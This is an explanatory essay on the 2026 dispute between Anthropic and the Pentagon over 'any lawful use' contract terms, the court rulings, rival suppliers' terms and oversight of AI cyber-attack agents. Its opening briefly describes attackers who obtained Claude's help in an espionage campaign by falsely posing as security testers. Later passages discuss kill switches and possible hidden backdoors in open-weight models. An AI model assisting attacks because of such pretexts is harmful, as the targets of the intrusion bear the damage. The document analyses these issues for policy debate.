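Training a model to refuse requests is a crude limit because the model can't check who is using it. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign got Claude's help by pretending to run legitimate security tests. A military unit that describes its purpose honestly may therefore be refused more often than a criminal who lies.

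### What Anthropic allowed before the dispute

Anthropic has long made exceptions for governments. Its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* let selected agencies use its models to analyse foreign intelligence, but kept the bans on designing or using weapons and on "malicious cyber operations". The word "malicious" left some doubt about whether a lawful wartime attack on an enemy network would break the rule.

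According to an unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (2025), Anthropic was planning in October 2025 to go further and let the Defense Department conduct cyber operations with Claude Gov, its version for government customers, as long as a human was in the loop. That condition would have been stricter than any public Pentagon rule on cyber weapons, but it is unclear whether any contract included it.

By March 2026, Anthropic was listing cyber operations among the military work it was proud to support. It named only two exceptions to the Pentagon's use of its models: fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The company may have kept other conditions in private, but it did not publicly defend requiring human approval for cyber-attacks.

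### "Any lawful use"

The dispute grew out of an AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. In it, he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than using models that do not behave quite as intended.

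Under a clause that permits any lawful use, a supplier can object to an illegal use but not to one it considers reckless. This leaves fewer safeguards on cyber weapons than on armed drones, because Directive 3000.09 requires testing and human judgement for drones but exempts cyber weapons. The legal limits on an attack agent are mainly the law of war, the rules on who may authorise an operation, and any secret rules.

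Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contract still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses a court opinion to reconstruct what followed. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

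Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. He told Fortune (2026) that current models were too unpredictable to take people completely out of the loop, though he was "not categorically against" such weapons. He also said he knew of no case in which a user had run into either limit. So the dispute was about what the Pentagon might want to do later and who would decide. In *Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) reports on emails between Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, that also suggest this.

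### The Pentagon's response and the court cases

President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, although MeriTalk reported in April that they could still use it in other work.

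Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the wider federal ban in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she found the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of "a saboteur who would poison its software". Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

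The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the label, though the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm in the meantime (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). On 25 September a panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared" that the company might change Claude's design to stop it performing functions the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

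On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice the law required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under one law, while the designation under the other is void unless the government wins on appeal.

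Katsas identified a real military problem. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will behave the same way next week, but the supplier can change it overnight. That is a better reason to refuse to buy the model, or to buy a fixed version, than to restrict what contractors use. Both cases concern the government's power over suppliers, so neither is likely to settle how much freedom an AI weapon should have.

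### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The published contract language is weaker. It allows "all lawful purposes" and prohibits the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

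The current directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so this clause adds little to it, especially for cyber weapons.

A second clause could matter more for cyber-attack. It prohibits the system from taking over "high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same laws and policies. US doctrine requires a military order for an offensive cyber operation, so an OpenAI model probably could not decide by itself to start one. But once an officer had given the order, the clause would not stop the model from choosing the route, the method or the next machine to attack, unless another rule reserved those choices for a person.

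OpenAI says in its FAQ that a later change in law or policy would not loosen the contract's limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. The published excerpt only partly supports this. It gives a date for Directive 3000.09 in a sentence about testing, but the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. If the Pentagon issues the revised directive that President Trump ordered in June, OpenAI and the Pentagon could disagree about which version applies.

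The technical terms may restrict the military more than the legal ones. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. The company argues that cloud-only access rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. This argument is reasonable for a drone that may lose its connection, but a cyber agent can do serious damage while a model in a data centre directs it over the internet.

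Cloud-only access would rule out some versions of ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's planned attack software, which is supposed to work on networks with no outside connection. Those versions would need a model that the Army could install on a captured device. A supplier can't monitor such a model or switch it off, and these operations are also the hardest for a commander to supervise.

In March OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use its services without a new agreement. The published wording does not exclude Cyber Command, which shares a leader with the NSA but is a military organisation. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the exclusion was in the contract.

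The Pentagon evidently also wanted models that refuse less often, but whether OpenAI agreed to this is disputed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) revealed a contract document that called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said it had rejected this wording in a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The equivalent passage in the 27 February contract is blacked out, so outsiders can't check either account.

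### What Google and the others accepted

Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that Google and xAI accepted "all lawful use" before OpenAI did and removed some restrictions from their models. Google later signed a deal for classified work, but the deal's terms do not appear to be public. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* notes.

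| Terms | Limit on cyber-attack | Limit on jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general usage policy | Bans malicious break-ins | None known, unless the jammer counts as a weapon |
| Anthropic's disputed Pentagon contract | None known, unless the attack is lethal and autonomous | None known, unless the jamming is lethal and autonomous |
| OpenAI's Pentagon contract | A person must make decisions that existing rules reserve for people | The same, and the weapons clause applies if the jammer counts as a weapon |
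| Google's and xAI's military terms | None known | None known |

Suppliers of language models have less influence over jamming, which barely features in this dispute. A jammer that has to react in milliseconds is more likely to run a small specialised model from a defence contractor than Claude or ChatGPT. A language model could still help planners choose which radars to jam, and the published military terms allow that.

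### Who gets the models that are best at hacking

Access can matter more than contract wording when only one or two companies have a model that can do the job. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Axios reported that at the end of April 2026 the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had access to it, but CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect government networks, did not. The White House was still negotiating wider access.

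The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so it was using a product from a company that the department had labelled a risk. Breaking Defense reported in June that the agency was still using Mythos and that President Trump's new memorandum on AI allowed a waiver for it. Public reports do not specify whether the NSA used Mythos to find flaws for defence, spying or attack. The agency could also give Cyber Command flaws it found with Mythos, even if the command had no access to the model.

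Rationing access to a model gives a supplier real influence only while its rivals lack a similar model or restrict theirs too. OpenAI was offering governments a competing model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, while the talks over Mythos continued.

### What is a limit worth if the user can switch?

Cyber Command wants its operators to be able to switch freely between models, including Chinese ones. Novotny, then its chief AI officer, told Axios that he was "zero percent concerned about politics". Hegseth's January strategy applies a similar idea across the department. It calls for designs that let another company replace a component without the main contractor's help, and for new models to be in use within 30 days of their public release.

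Armed forces have ordinary reasons to use models from more than one supplier. A model that is best at analysing code may be poor at planning, and a force that depends on one supplier is vulnerable if that supplier fails. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also suit isolated networks. The developers of a Chinese open-weight model can't monitor or cut off an American user, but they may have trained hidden weaknesses into it that testers may not find.

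The same design weakens every supplier's limits. If Anthropic refuses a task and a rival accepts it, Anthropic loses a contract, while the military faces some inconvenience. Each company therefore has a reason to loosen its terms before the others do. A limit shared by all the leading suppliers would be much harder to avoid, but by 2026 Google, xAI and OpenAI had all accepted some version of a "lawful use" standard.

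Switching still takes time. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that staff had built it into a lot of their work. The replacement may also be worse at the task. The British tests on practice networks found large differences between older and newer models, so a military that had to fall back on an older one might no longer have an agent that could break into a well-protected network by itself. A supplier's limit therefore can't permanently prevent a use of AI, but it can delay it for as long as the supplier stays ahead, which might give officials time to write a rule.

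### No off switch for suppliers

Under NSPM-11, a White House memorandum of June 2026, national security agencies must use "contractual clauses or other means" to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which American forces depend, or alter it substantially without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time and must report each one to the White House.

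The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* summarises the demand as no "kill switches". The demand makes military sense. If a supplier could switch off a model during an operation, troops might die because of a commercial dispute or an enemy break-in to the supplier's systems.

The demand seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to keep "full discretion" over its safety filters, because a filter that blocks a request prevents use of at least that function. The two may be compatible if, as in the White House's summary, the ban covers only interference "without prior approval". On that reading, the government could approve a set of filters in advance, but OpenAI could not tighten them on its own after discovering a new danger. OpenAI has not published a revised contract that settles the point.

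Removing the supplier's ability to switch off a model also removes a possible safeguard. A supplier may be the first to learn that a model behaves dangerously, because it sees the model fail for other customers. NSPM-11 lets the supplier warn the government, but only the government could then decide whether to stop using the model. The military's own means of stopping a system therefore matter more, but the military may have no such means on an isolated network.

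### Who should set the limits?

In principle, there is a strong case for leaving the limits to government, because voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, while Amodei and OpenAI's board are unelected. Companies also have commercial reasons to tighten their limits one year and loosen them the next. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that it was worrying for companies to make decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations". Her objection applies to companies that agree to weaken safeguards as well as to those that insist on them.

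Anthropic has said that operational decisions belong to the military, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that private companies could not go on settling these questions in the long term. He wanted Congress to settle them but thought lawmakers were too slow.

The opposing argument starts from gaps in the government's written policy. The directive on autonomous weapons exempts cyber weapons. EPIC points out that the Biden administration's policy came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI and required extra scrutiny for others, and that NSPM-11 put nothing similar in its place. Where public policy sets no limit, a contract may be the only written one that outsiders see. Refusing to sell a product for one purpose also doesn't stop a government from buying it elsewhere or passing a law.

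This argument defends a supplier's right to refuse well, but it describes current contracts too generously. None of the published military terms requires a person to approve the steps of a cyber-attack, and the only reported plan for a human in the loop came from an unnamed source. Contracts are also poorly suited to setting public rules, because the parties can change them in secret and a foreign hospital harmed by an AI agent has no say in them.

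Congress could set a better limit than the companies do. The Senate committee's defence bill would require autonomous weapons to let operators intervene or shut them down, and to record how they select targets, according to the Arms Control Association. The House version defers more to the Pentagon. If Congress explicitly applied the Senate's requirements to cyber agents, they would bind the military whichever company's model it used.
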